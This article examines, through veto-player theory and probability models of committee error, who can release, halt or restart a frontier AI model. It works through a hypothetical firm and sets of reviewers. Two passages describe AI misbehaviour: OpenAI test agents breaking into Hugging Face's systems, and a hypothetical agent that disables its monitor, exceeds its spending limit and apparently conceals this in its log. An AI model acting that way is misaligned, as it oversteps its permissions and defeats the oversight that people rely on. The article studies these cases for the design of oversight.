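# How the number of veto players affects decisions to deploy or pause frontier AI

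## Who decides whether a frontier AI model runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train these models on large clusters of specialised processors and sell access to them. Customers use them to answer questions, write text and, increasingly, carry out tasks through agents. Agents are programs that can use a model to open files, run code, browse the web and send instructions to other systems with little human involvement.

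Executives, directors, investors, suppliers, regulators, courts and governments all influence whether a frontier AI model is trained, sold or shut down, but none of them controls every decision. In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a decision. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied how the number of veto players affects a government's ability to change course. If evidence appears that an AI model is escaping its developer's control, having many veto players might help or hinder a shutdown.

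### The decisions

Five decisions need separating, because different people often make them.

- Training: the company starts a training run, the long computation in which the model acquires its abilities, and may later extend it or cut it short.
- Internal testing: staff and automated agents use the model before any customer does. Harm can begin at this stage, as it did in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
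- Release: the company gives customers access, or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which nobody can recall afterwards.
- Continued operation: the company keeps a released model running. Usually this takes no signature at all.
- Restart: after a halt, somebody decides whether the model may run again, and on what conditions.

A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing, release or operation, and a company can pause one of these while the others continue. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three frameworks provide for delaying or withholding development or release, but none provides for halting a model that is already running.

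*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, made after staff have chosen which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. These earlier choices therefore partly settle the question before it reaches a body that votes only on release.

### What a misalignment warning looks like

A misalignment warning is evidence that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, or evades their control. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report certain incidents, including some warnings of this kind. Developers must report when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic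 risk. Perez points out that neither law gives anybody the authority to interrupt the model.

In a hypothetical example, a company called Northmoor runs a model called N4. About 3,000 organisations, including hospitals, use N4 agents to order supplies. An engineer compares two copies of an agent's activity log and finds an eleven-minute gap in the copy that the agent can edit. The protected copy shows that during those minutes the agent switched off a monitoring program, placed orders above its spending limit, and switched the monitor back on. This could be concealment or a software fault that looks like it. N5, a successor that Northmoor trained by the same methods, is awaiting release.

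The engineer's uncertainty is realistic. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the company grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Whoever decides during such an interval can make two kinds of mistake. Northmoor could leave N4 running when it is dangerous, which is a missed stop, or halt it when it is safe, which is a false stop and needlessly deprives hospitals of a service they rely on.

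### Veto players, stop power and restart power

The political scientist George Tsebelis defined veto players in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as the individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. He argued that the potential for change falls as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move further apart, and as each collective player becomes more united internally.

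The status quo is whatever continues if nobody reaches a new decision. Tsebelis (2002) concedes in *Veto Players* that "default outcome" would be the more exact phrase, and it is useful for AI because there can be more than one default at once. At Northmoor, the defaults are that N5 stays unreleased and N4 keeps running.

Stop power is the authority to halt a system without anyone else's consent. Restart power is the authority to lift a halt or refuse to lift it.

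Northmoor's rules require the chief executive, the board and a safety committee all to consent before any release. Each is therefore a veto player over N5, and the board can keep N5 off the market by withholding its vote. That veto does not let the board stop N4, which is already running, because the rules don't cover withdrawing a model and the chief executive's staff operate the servers. To halt N4, the directors must persuade the chief executive or replace her, which may take days.

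Suppose the chief executive does halt N4, and another rule allows service to resume only with the safety committee's signature. The committee can then prolong the halt by refusing to sign, even though it could not have ordered the halt itself. Few real organisations have settled who may authorise a return to service. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies this.

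### The bodies involved

The following bodies have a part in these decisions. Their exact powers depend on the country, the company's rules and its contracts.

- The chief executive usually directs training, release and the servers, and can order a halt alone.
- The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and can reserve decisions such as a release for its own consent. It does not normally operate anything.
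- A safety committee reviews test results and advises. It has a veto only where the company's rules grant one.
- Investors cannot switch off a model, but they can vote their shares or refuse further money.
- A cloud supplier can shut down servers it owns or decline to provide more, within the limits of its contracts.
- A customer can stop its own use. Under the European Union's AI Act it must do so if it has reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk, but the system keeps running for everybody else.
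- A regulator can do what its statute allows. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, whereas no American law written for AI gives an agency power over a running system.
- A court can order a halt or set aside a regulator's order, once somebody brings a case.
- A legislature can create or remove the powers of the other public bodies, and can attach conditions to public money. It seldom acts within the hours or days that a warning may leave.
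- A foreign government can close its own market to a model or restrict exports of the processors on which the model depends. It has little direct hold over servers abroad.

Outside evaluators, whom some companies have agreed to admit, do not quite belong on this list. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They place evaluators in the second category because evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot halt anything.

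Formal authority to stop a model and the physical means of stopping it also belong to different parties. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. The developer typically controls the model and the servers it runs on. The customer controls the agent's connections to tools, and either the customer or a cloud company controls the server that runs the agent's program. Chip makers or regulators control access to the processors, and a utility or data centre controls the electricity. Interrupting the agent at any one of these places can leave activity going elsewhere. For example, if Northmoor stops N4 from producing output, the supply orders N4 has already sent still arrive. A regulator with full legal authority over Northmoor would still need several firms to act, and a cloud company able to shut down the agent's server may have no legal duty to do so.

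### Two opposing claims

One view holds that giving more bodies a veto makes everybody safer. A reckless release then requires several parties to be wrong or complicit at once, and a warning is harder to suppress once several independent offices have received it. The idea is much older than AI. Montesquieu praised a legislature whose two chambers check each other by "the mutual privilege of refusing", and James Madison expected harmful schemes to become less likely the more the two chambers differed. The argument is especially strong when a developer judges its own product, because the developer knows most about the model but also has a financial interest in keeping it running.

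Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the rocket launch as a template. Before lift-off, a controller asks every station in turn, and any station can hold the rocket with a "no-go" without having to persuade the others. They also collect fifty older devices for saying no, including the devil's advocate, a Catholic Church official who for about four centuries argued against candidates for sainthood. Canonisations rose sharply after the Church stripped the office of its power in 1983. The rise is evidence that an official objector reduces approvals, but it doesn't show whether the later decisions were worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues also chose their fifty cases to illustrate an argument, not to test it.

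The other view is that a timely shutdown becomes less likely as more bodies have a say. Each additional party needs time to understand the evidence, has its own interests to protect, and can wait for somebody else to take the blame. Tsebelis argues more generally that large departures from the status quo become impossible when veto players are many, far apart in their aims and internally united, and shutting down a model that is already running is a large departure.

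*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how responsibility is lost as more actors share a decision. The paper is about military AI, but the reasoning carries over. In a chain of *n* actors, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, where α is the probability that each further actor coordinates with the rest. With the paper's default values, α = 0.95 and six actors, the share is about 13 per cent. If one body holds a binding power to halt, the share rises to 100 per cent. Both results follow from the paper's assumptions and are not based on data. The model still shows that a person can believe long chains of authority are dangerous and also want to add a body to the chain, so long as that body can act alone.

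The two views could both be true, in which case divided authority blocks reckless deployment and decisive shutdown alike. Tsebelis makes a similar argument about budget deficits. He argues that multiple veto players preserve whatever a country is used to, which meant high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland, and he rejects the common claim that divided governments cause deficits. He therefore declines to call policy stability good or bad in general, since that depends on whether the status quo is desirable and whether a shock has upset an arrangement that used to work. A misalignment warning is a shock of this kind, because everybody wanted to leave N4 running until the warning arrived.

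### Why a count of bodies is not enough

Whether ten bodies are more cautious, or slower, than three depends on whether each must consent or can act alone. Veto power in the political science sense presupposes a rule of unanimity, as Ganghof (2003) notes in a review of the field. Sahoo and colleagues instead use "veto" to mean a power to halt, which is much closer to stop power. Two people who both recommend "more vetoes" can therefore mean arrangements with opposite effects on a running model.

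| Rule | What one body can do | Effect of adding a body |
|---|---|---|
| All must consent to a release | Keep the model unreleased | Release becomes harder |
| All must consent to a halt | Keep the model running | A halt becomes harder |
| Any one may order a halt | Stop the model | A halt becomes easier, and false stops more likely |
| All must consent to a restart | Keep the model off | A restart becomes harder |

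An organisation can combine these rules. Northmoor could let any of five bodies halt N4 but require all five to agree before it resumes. Missed stops would then be rare, but false stops would last a long time. Northmoor could also make stopping the default. Perez discusses proposals for processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. If all five bodies had to agree to each renewal, any one of them could shut the model down by refusing to renew.

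The independence of veto players matters as well as their number. If the chief executive appoints the safety committee and sets its members' pay, the committee may not exercise independent judgement, even though its approval is required.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show what a decision rule leads to when the bodies that decide have specified aims and error rates, but they cannot establish that real directors or officials behave that way. Laboratory experiments and crisis exercises allow a fair comparison of how people act under different rules, though the participants have little to lose. Statistical studies of past crises cover real governments under pressure, but countries with many veto players differ from the rest in other ways too, and findings about financial crises may not apply to a malfunctioning AI system.

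The histories of other hazardous technologies, such as aviation, record who stopped a system, how long that took and who allowed it to resume. Famous accidents are easier to find in those records than warnings that somebody handled well. Legal texts and company policies show who holds a power on paper, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat that power as only a claim until somebody has used it or tested it under independent observation. The actual stops and pauses of 2023 to 2026 are therefore especially important evidence. They involve frontier AI and the companies that develop it, but they are few, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that stopped the systems.

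## The veto-player model applied to a pause

George Tsebelis built his theory to compare countries by how easily they can change policy. Political scientists had usually sorted them by type, such as presidential or parliamentary. Italy and the United States have little in common constitutionally, but Tsebelis groups them together because in both countries several players must agree before a law changes. Greece and the United Kingdom each have a single veto player, so a new government can quickly reverse its predecessor's laws. The same reasoning applies to any group whose members must all consent, including a company, a regulator and a foreign government deciding together how an AI model runs.

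*Decision Making in Political Systems* counts the parties in a governing coalition as veto players, along with presidents and parliaments. A party whose partners keep overruling it can resign and force them to form a new government, even though no constitution requires its consent.

### Winset and core

In the theory, policies are points on a line or in a space. Each player has an ideal point, the policy it wants most, and accepts any proposal closer to that point than the status quo is. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player accepts in place of the status quo. If the winset is empty, policy stays the same. If it is small, large changes are impossible, and players may not bother with small ones when change takes time and effort.

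The number of veto players, the distance between them and their internal unity all affect the size of the winset. Adding a player can never enlarge it, because any policy that satisfies five players also satisfies the first four. Moving two players further apart along the same line cannot enlarge it either. If the members of a body that votes by majority disagree among themselves, different majorities can form behind different proposals, and the body may accept changes that a united one would refuse. *Decision Making in Political Systems* puts the outer limit of what such a body can accept at *d* + 2*r* from its centre, where *d* is the distance from the centre to the status quo and *r* measures how spread out the members are. Internal disagreement has this effect only when a decision has two or more dimensions, because on a single line a board with an odd number of directors votes as its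 middle director would.

The core is the set of policies that nobody can change once in place, because at least one veto player would object to any alternative. When every veto player must consent and policies lie on a line, the core runs from the lowest ideal policy among the players to the highest. Any move within that range takes the policy further from the ideal of the player at one end.

### Four players and two starting points

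For example, the options for Northmoor's hypothetical model N4 can be placed on a scale from 0 (unrestricted operation) to 100 (full shutdown). At 10, N4's agents order hospital supplies under light monitoring. At 30, a person must approve every large order. At 60, only a few customers have access, and staff check each action before it takes effect.

Suppose, unlike in the earlier example, that four parties must all consent to any change, tighter or looser: the chief executive, the board, the national regulator, and an allied government that hosts some of the servers. This example ignores any approval the allied government may need at home. The same four parties also decide about the unreleased N5, and each has the same ideal for both models.

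| Player | Ideal | Accepts if N4 is running at 10 | Accepts if N5 is unreleased at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 25 | 10 to 40 | Any loosening |
| Board | 45 | 10 to 80 | Any loosening |
| Regulator | 60 | Any tightening | 20 to 100 |
| Allied government | 75 | Any tightening | 50 to 100 |
| All four | | 10 to 40 | 50 to 100 |

The engineer reports the eleven-minute gap in the log while N4 is running at 10. The chief executive's ideal is 25, so she accepts anything from 10 up to 40, which is as far from her ideal as 10 is. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) gives the general formula, in which a player with ideal *x* accepts policies between the status quo *q* and 2*x* − *q*. The other three would accept more than she does, but they need her consent, so the winset runs from 10 to 40.

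A full shutdown therefore fails. A player prefers 100 to 10 only if its ideal is above 55, the midpoint between them. The regulator and the allied government have ideals above 55, but the chief executive and the board do not.

N5 starts from 100 because it is unreleased. Here the allied government is the hardest player to satisfy, and it accepts nothing below 50. An unrestricted release fails because both the allied government and the regulator would rather keep N5 off the market. The four players therefore block a shutdown of N4 and an unrestricted release of N5, although each player's preferences are the same in both cases. Even if the two models were technically identical, the players would treat them differently only because N4 was already running.

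The core runs from 25 to 75. Suppose Northmoor had responded to an earlier scare by moving N4 from 10 to 30. At 30, the chief executive wants looser rules and the other three want tighter ones, so N4 stays there. All four would have accepted a move from 10 to 39. A quick half-measure can therefore prevent the group from agreeing on a stronger one later.

### Who makes the proposal

The choice among policies in the winset depends on the agenda setter, the player who makes a "take it or leave it" offer to the others. With N4 at 10, the chief executive would propose 25, her ideal. Any of the other three would propose 40, the most she will tolerate. With N5 at 100, the chief executive and the board would propose 50, the regulator 60 and the allied government 75. Each proposal assumes that an indifferent player says yes. Control of the agenda moves the result by up to 15 points for N4 and 25 for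 N5, but N5 ends up more restricted than N4 whoever makes the offers.

Tsebelis (2000) argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that the American Congress has the upper hand in law-making because it writes the bills, and the president can only sign or veto them. The Clinton administration spent two years drafting a health-care plan, but congressional committees then proposed so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed. A safety committee that can reject a release plan but cannot write one is in a similar position to the president. Tsebelis traces his argument to the Roman historian Livy, who described tribunes losing respect because they had a veto but no share in executive power.

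The advantage of proposing shrinks with the winset. When N4 is stuck at 30, it makes no difference who drafts the options.

### Adding and removing players

If Northmoor's rules no longer required the board's consent, the group would still accept 10 to 40 for N4 and 50 to 100 for N5, and the core would still run from 25 to 75. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A veto player whose ideal lies between those of existing players does not affect the outcome.

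If every existing player prefers a new policy to the status quo, then all their ideal policies lie on the new policy's side of the midpoint between it and the status quo. A player positioned between the existing players is also on that side, so it prefers the new policy too. The same argument holds in more than one dimension, where a dividing line or plane replaces the midpoint.

Absorption makes a simple count of bodies misleading, because many of them may be redundant. Ten committees with ideals between 25 and 75 would leave Northmoor's options exactly as they are. (A redundant reviewer may still catch a mistake that the others miss, a possibility that the theory leaves out.)

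A new veto player whose ideal lies outside the existing range can matter a great deal, but only in one direction. Suppose an investor with an ideal of 5 gains a veto. With N4 at 10, the investor accepts only looser rules and everyone else accepts only tighter ones, so the rules cannot be tightened. For N5, the investor's veto changes nothing, because the investor accepts any loosening and the allied government still insists on at least 50.

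A very cautious new veto player has the opposite effect. A safety committee with an ideal of 90 would accept nothing below 80 for N5, which makes release much harder. It would not make N4 easier to halt, because the chief executive would still refuse anything above 40. Giving the most cautious people a veto therefore helps control releases but is a poor way to obtain a shutdown. To make stronger restrictions on N4 possible, Northmoor would have to take a veto away. Removing the chief executive's veto would raise the limit from 40 to 80, and removing the board's veto as well would allow a full shutdown to pass.

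Changing the voting rule can have a similar effect. If any three of the four could decide, they could tighten N4 as far as 80 and loosen N5 as far as 20. Majority voting makes it easier for the group to impose a severe restriction or approve a risky release. In 1987, European governments replaced unanimity with a qualified majority for much of their joint legislation. Tsebelis credits the new rule with hundreds of measures that completed the single market within five years.

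Absences can push a rule back towards unanimity when a body requires a yes from more than half of all its members, including those who are away. If a share *a* of the members is missing, the required share of those present is (1/2)/(1 − *a*). With a third missing it is three-quarters, and with half missing everyone present must agree. Tsebelis developed this point for the European Parliament, whose members often had to be in other cities, but it also applies to a board that has to meet on a Sunday night because of a warning.

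### Which assumptions hold in an emergency

The theory holds each player's ideal policy fixed, but a warning may change it. Ganghof distinguishes the outcomes people want from the policies they choose to achieve them. New evidence can change which policy people prefer without changing the outcomes they want, because it changes their beliefs about what the policy will do. His example is the American tax reform of 1986. After it, the Labor governments of Australia and New Zealand, which did not in principle favour lower taxes for the rich, cut taxes about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did in Britain. Ganghof infers that finance ministers everywhere had changed their minds about what high tax rates would achieve. Australia's Senate also held a veto, but the cuts still passed.

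The outcome for N4 depends mainly on whose ideal moves. Suppose the board, the regulator and the allied government raise their ideals to 90 after seeing the log, but the chief executive stays at 25. The group still cannot go above 40. If she moves to 40, the limit becomes 70, and if she moves to 60, a full shutdown can pass. Under a unanimity rule, a warning therefore has to convince the least cautious veto player, and it may have no effect if it alarms only the others. N4 is easiest to halt when the evidence is so clear that the players' interests no longer matter much.

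An ambiguous warning could also move the players' ideal points further apart. The engineer might take the log as evidence of concealment, while the chief executive blames a software fault. Even people who share a goal can disagree about policy when they work under different constraints. According to Ganghof, German judges and political parties both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But parties have to weigh that principle against budgets and elections, while the Constitutional Court considers what is legally defensible. As a result, the court became an important veto player over taxation. Different constraints could likewise lead a safety committee to disagree with the chief executive who appointed it.

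Using a single scale is another simplification. The four players might disagree about how long a pause should last, which hospitals keep access, or who pays for the disruption. If they care about different things, they can trade concessions. The theory excludes side payments because, as Tsebelis acknowledges, almost any outcome becomes possible once players can buy each other's consent.

Bargaining can produce much stronger restrictions than the basic theory allows, though not necessarily a shutdown. In Northmoor's case, if each player's loss is measured by its distance from its ideal and payments can offset losses point for point, tightening N4 from 10 to 70 would leave the chief executive 30 points worse off and the other three players 110 points better off in total. They could compensate her, perhaps with public money for lost revenue or protection from lawsuits, and still be better off.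 A full shutdown would leave the chief executive and the board 80 points worse off in total, but the regulator and the allied government only 50 points better off, so compensation among the four would not be enough.

The scale also assumes that intermediate settings exist. If Northmoor can only leave N4's agents on or switch them off, the choice is between 10 and 100, and N4 stays at 10. Tools for partly restricting the agents would give the players an option they can all accept.

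Players in Tsebelis's theory vote sincerely, meaning they accept any improvement on the status quo, however small. Ganghof points out that opposition parties often refuse improvements because a deal would help the government at the next election. He expresses a player's willingness to accept improvements as a sacrifice ratio, which is always one in Tsebelis's theory. The ratio is the distance between the player's ideal policy and the worst policy it will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo.

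A regulator might fear that it would share the blame for any later harm if it approved a weak restriction. With N4 at 10, the regulator's ideal is 50 points away. If its sacrifice ratio is 0.6, it rejects anything below 30, so the chief executive must offer 30 instead of 25, and the regulator benefits from its tougher stance. If the ratio is 0.3, the regulator rejects anything below 45 and the chief executive rejects anything above 40. No proposal is acceptable to both, so N4 continues at 10, and the regulator's wish to avoid blame leaves the hospitals with no new protection.

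Finally, applying the theory requires a list of veto players, and legal texts don't reliably identify them. *Veto Games*, a formal analysis of vetoes over legislation, notes that a veto that a simple majority can override has the same effect as no veto. A Northmoor safety committee would have no effective veto if the board majority that approved a release could also overrule the committee's objection. Players can also sometimes avoid a veto by choosing a different procedure. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign government ordinances, the right-wing majority in the French parliament passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. A developer might similarly try to avoid a veto by describing a release as a limited preview.

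The power to delay a decision matters more in an urgent pause than it does in veto-player theory. *Decision Making in Political Systems* does not count the upper houses of Britain and Austria as veto players, because they can delay a law but not defeat it. That makes sense for legislation, which can wait. But when a warning leaves only hours to act, a body that can delay a shutdown for two weeks effectively has a veto over it.

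People with no legal role may also be indispensable, since engineers would have to carry out even a unanimous decision to halt N4.

### Researchers as an unofficial veto player

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020), an early application of the theory to AI, treated the American dispute over autonomous weapons as a contest among three players: the government, the managers of AI organisations and their employees. AI researchers did not generally work on such weapons at the time. The government and the managers of several organisations wanted them to, but many employees refused. Belfield suggests that managers and officials had prepared for only two players and were surprised that employees were a third.

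The best-known case was Google's work on Project Maven, an AI programme of the US Department of Defense. In April 2018, 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes much of the employees' power to the scarcity of AI specialists. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Employers could not easily replace staff who left. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had quit a company over products they thought harmful to society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general.

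Employees fit the definition of a veto player only loosely, since no rule required their consent and they did not all agree. Their power also suited the status quo they were defending. Researchers can prevent a new weapon from being built by refusing to work on it, but N4 would keep running for some time after its engineers walked out. Belfield notes that such products need constant maintenance, so a walkout would eventually disrupt N4, but perhaps not within the hours or days that matter after a warning.

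Belfield expected the supply of trained people to grow but left open whether demand would keep pace and whether the community would stay united. Later events at Google suggest that its employees lost influence over military and government work. In April 2024 the company fired more than two dozen workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Both events concern one company, and neither shows how much influence researchers would have over a pause prompted by a misalignment warning, where they would know more than anyone else about the danger.

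### Permission that lapses

Google ended its work on Project Maven by declining to renew the contract, so it did not have to cancel mid-term. This helped the objectors, because the work would end unless the company chose to continue it. Legislatures seldom give opponents of an existing policy that advantage. Tsebelis cites data on 541 bills in eighteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. On 73 per cent of them, parliament's final vote was between the bill and the status quo, so existing policy continued if the bill failed.

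Suppose N4 may run at 10 only until Friday and then shuts down unless all four players agree to a renewal. The players now compare proposals with a shutdown, at 100, instead of with 10, and the only policies all four accept are between 50 and 100. The regulator and the allied government refuse to renew at 10 because they would rather see N4 switched off. The best offer the chief executive can get approved is 50. N4 ends up 40 points more restricted than before, although nobody has changed their mind or gained a vote. The investor with an ideal of 5, who could block any tightening while N4 ran by default, now accepts whatever renewal is on offer because a shutdown would be worse.

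Letting a single body order a stop has much the same effect. If the allied government could halt N4 alone, it would, because it prefers 100 to 10. Negotiations over a restart would then begin from 100. The chief executive might offer tighter rules in advance to avoid a halt.

A milder fallback can lead to a stricter final setting. Suppose an expired permission moved N4 to 70, a severe restriction but not a shutdown. N4 would stay there, because 70 is inside the core and the allied government would refuse any loosening. A fallback of 100 would be a total shutdown, which the allied government also dislikes, so the final setting could be 50.

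*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) develops the proposal for AI chips that need periodic authorisation. A small security processor on each chip could enforce rules agreed between governments. If the approvers did not replace a set of rules before it expired, the chips would revert to a stricter baseline. Since a single approver could halt much of the industry by withholding consent, Aarne and Petrie also consider approval by supermajority, and extending the existing rules while the approvers disagree. An extension weakens the threat, but it also restores some of the old default, because a player who prefers the current rules can keep them in force by continuing to disagree.

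The mechanism would also have to be secure. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in an operating-licence system might let one group of countries restrict another's chips. They suggest that blocs which distrust each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. This design would build a unanimity rule into the hardware, with "off" as the default.

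Experience in other fields gives some support to permission that lapses. Sahoo and colleagues compare nuclear non-proliferation, ethics review of research and export controls, and conclude that vetoes work at specific decision points, such as the transfer of a product, and that automatic consequences are more effective than penalties that someone must choose to impose. A model in continuous operation has few natural decision points, and an expiry date would create them. However, Sahoo and colleagues describe all three regimes as partly successful, and their comparison does not test expiry dates.

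The main drawback of shorter permissions is a higher risk of false stops. A renewal could fail because officials are on holiday, or because one government wants a concession on an unrelated matter. Suppose each renewal has a 2 per cent chance of failing for reasons unrelated to safety. The chance of at least one such shutdown in a year is about 22 per cent with monthly renewals and about 65 per cent with weekly ones. Shorter permissions give the players more opportunities to act on a warning, but Northmoor's hospitals would need another way to order supplies during a shutdown.

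## Models of error when several bodies must agree

Players in the veto-player model disagree because they want different things. In another group of models, everyone wants the same result, such as running safe AI systems and stopping dangerous ones, but anyone can misread the evidence. Northmoor's board, safety committee and regulator might all want to halt N4 if it is hiding its actions, but disagree about whether the eleven-minute gap in the log shows that it is.

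### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In the 1980s the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built models of this kind to compare bureaucratic economies with markets. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they start from the observation that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and argue that the arrangement of decision makers within an organisation affects how these individual errors add up.

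Sah and Stiglitz compare hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, where one approval is enough. An earlier version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), gives an example. If one firm in a market rejects a profitable idea for a new product, another may accept it, but if a single bureau makes all such decisions and rejects the idea, nobody uses it. Another firm may also accept an unprofitable idea that the first rejected, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

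The formulas follow from multiplying probabilities. Suppose that *n* reviewers independently judge a given kind of AI model, and each approves it with probability *p*. The probability that all *n* approve is *p*^*n*. A polyarchy rejects the AI model only if every reviewer rejects it, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of approval is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees, in which at least *k* of the *n* members must approve. If each member approves independently with probability *p*, the committee's probability of approval is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. For two out of three, this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. A hierarchy has the same acceptance rule as a committee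 with *k* = *n*, and a polyarchy has the same rule as one with *k* = 1.

Suppose each reviewer at Northmoor passes an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. These rates are illustrative.

| Rule for release | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 90% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 97.2% |
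| Any one of three may approve | 48.8% | 99.9% |

Requiring three approvals cuts the rate of unsafe releases to one twenty-fifth of a single reviewer's rate, but it also blocks 27.1 per cent of safe models, compared with 10 per cent for a single reviewer. A two-thirds majority releases fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does.

Sah and Stiglitz point out that with two reviewers, the rule matters only when they disagree. A polyarchy accepts those cases and a hierarchy rejects them. At the rates above, the reviewers would disagree on 18 per cent of safe models and 32 per cent of unsafe ones. If one model in ten is unsafe, rejecting every split verdict blocks about five safe models for each unsafe one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to block a safe one.

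### Rules for stopping

The same formulas apply when the bodies vote on whether to halt. Suppose each of three bodies recognises a real danger with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. The last two columns of the table assume 100 warnings, of which ten are real.

| Rule for stopping | Real dangers stopped | Safe models halted | Missed stops per 100 warnings | False stops per 100 warnings |
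|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51.2% | 0.1% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Two of three must agree | 89.6% | 2.8% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Any one may stop | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.1 | 24.4 |

If three bodies must all agree to stop a danger, and each recognises four out of five real dangers, almost half of those dangers continue. Better judgement reduces this share only slowly. If each body recognised 95 per cent of dangers, the three together would still miss about 14 per cent.

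The release and stop figures mirror each other because the error rates are the same. A reviewer who passes 20 per cent of unsafe models recognises the other 80 per cent as unsafe. Letting any one body stop a model therefore has the same effect as requiring all three to approve its continued operation, and both rules leave 0.8 per cent of dangerous models running. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, requiring every unit's approval is equivalent to letting any unit veto. They add that a veto needs more coordination, since a unit that rejects a project must tell the others. At Northmoor, a regulator's stop order would have to reach the staff who run the servers.

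If Northmoor required all three bodies to consent to both releases and halts, it would release only 0.8 per cent of unsafe models but fail to stop 48.8 per cent of the dangers in models already running. Unanimity can therefore block both unsafe releases and necessary halts, even when the bodies have no conflicting interests.

Adding bodies need not make stopping harder if the number of votes required to stop also changes. With ten independent bodies, requiring all of them to agree to a halt would stop only 11 per cent of real dangers, while letting any one of them order a halt would stop 65 per cent of safe models. If any four of the ten could order a halt, they would stop 99.9 per cent of dangers and only 1.3 per cent of safe models. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of required votes rises with the size of a committee, but by less than one vote for each added member. They also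 note that a very large committee would make almost no mistakes if the required share of votes lay between its members' probabilities of approving a bad project and a good one. For stopping N4, any share between 10 and 80 per cent would work. Real organisations cannot make a committee that large because every evaluation takes time and money.

*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a note on hierarchies and polyarchies, also concludes that organisations using either pure form have usually chosen a suboptimal system.

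### When reviewers share information

The calculations so far assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time all three rely on one common judgement, and judge independently the rest of the time. The probability that they all approve an unsafe model is then

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104.

Unsafe approvals rise from 0.8 to 10.4 per cent. Safe approvals also rise, from 72.9 to about 81.5 per cent, because the reviewers agree more often whether they are right or wrong.

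Adding more reviewers of the same kind would barely help. If ten had to approve, 10 per cent of unsafe models would still pass, because half the time all ten would share a single judgement. The additional reviewers would mostly block safe models, whose approval rate would fall to about 62 per cent. Two reviewers with entirely separate evidence would do better than three who share a judgement half the time. The two would approve only 4 per cent of unsafe models and 81 per cent of safe ones.

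Several bodies can make the same error if they all rely on the developer's own evaluation. Suppose Northmoor's staff test N5 and write one report, which the board, the safety committee and the regulator all use. If the staff chose tests that could not reveal concealment, all three bodies may approve N5 for the same mistaken reason. A second reviewer would help catch a careless reading of the report, but not a problem the report leaves out. A regulator that ran its own tests, or obtained the protected copy of an agent's log, would add more protection than another committee reading the same report.

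Clemen and Winkler (1985) proved more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. When *n* sources are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a common estimate of that smaller number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). In the Northmoor example *ρ* is 0.5, so three reviewers count as 1.5 independent ones. Adding more reviewers could never raise that number above 1/*ρ*, or two.

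Two experiments with AI judges, language models that mark other systems' work, show how much correlated errors can reduce the number of independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items with known answers and found an average error correlation of 0.391, which made them worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. About half of the mistaken labels on those items came from a shared tendency to find contradictions where there were none.

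*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten language-model judges comparing 1,133 pairs of answers provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training did not remove the shared errors. Neither experiment measures dependence among directors or regulators, who may share fewer or more sources. But if the board, the committee and the regulator each asked a different language model to check N4's logs, the difference in brand would be weak evidence that the three opinions were independent.

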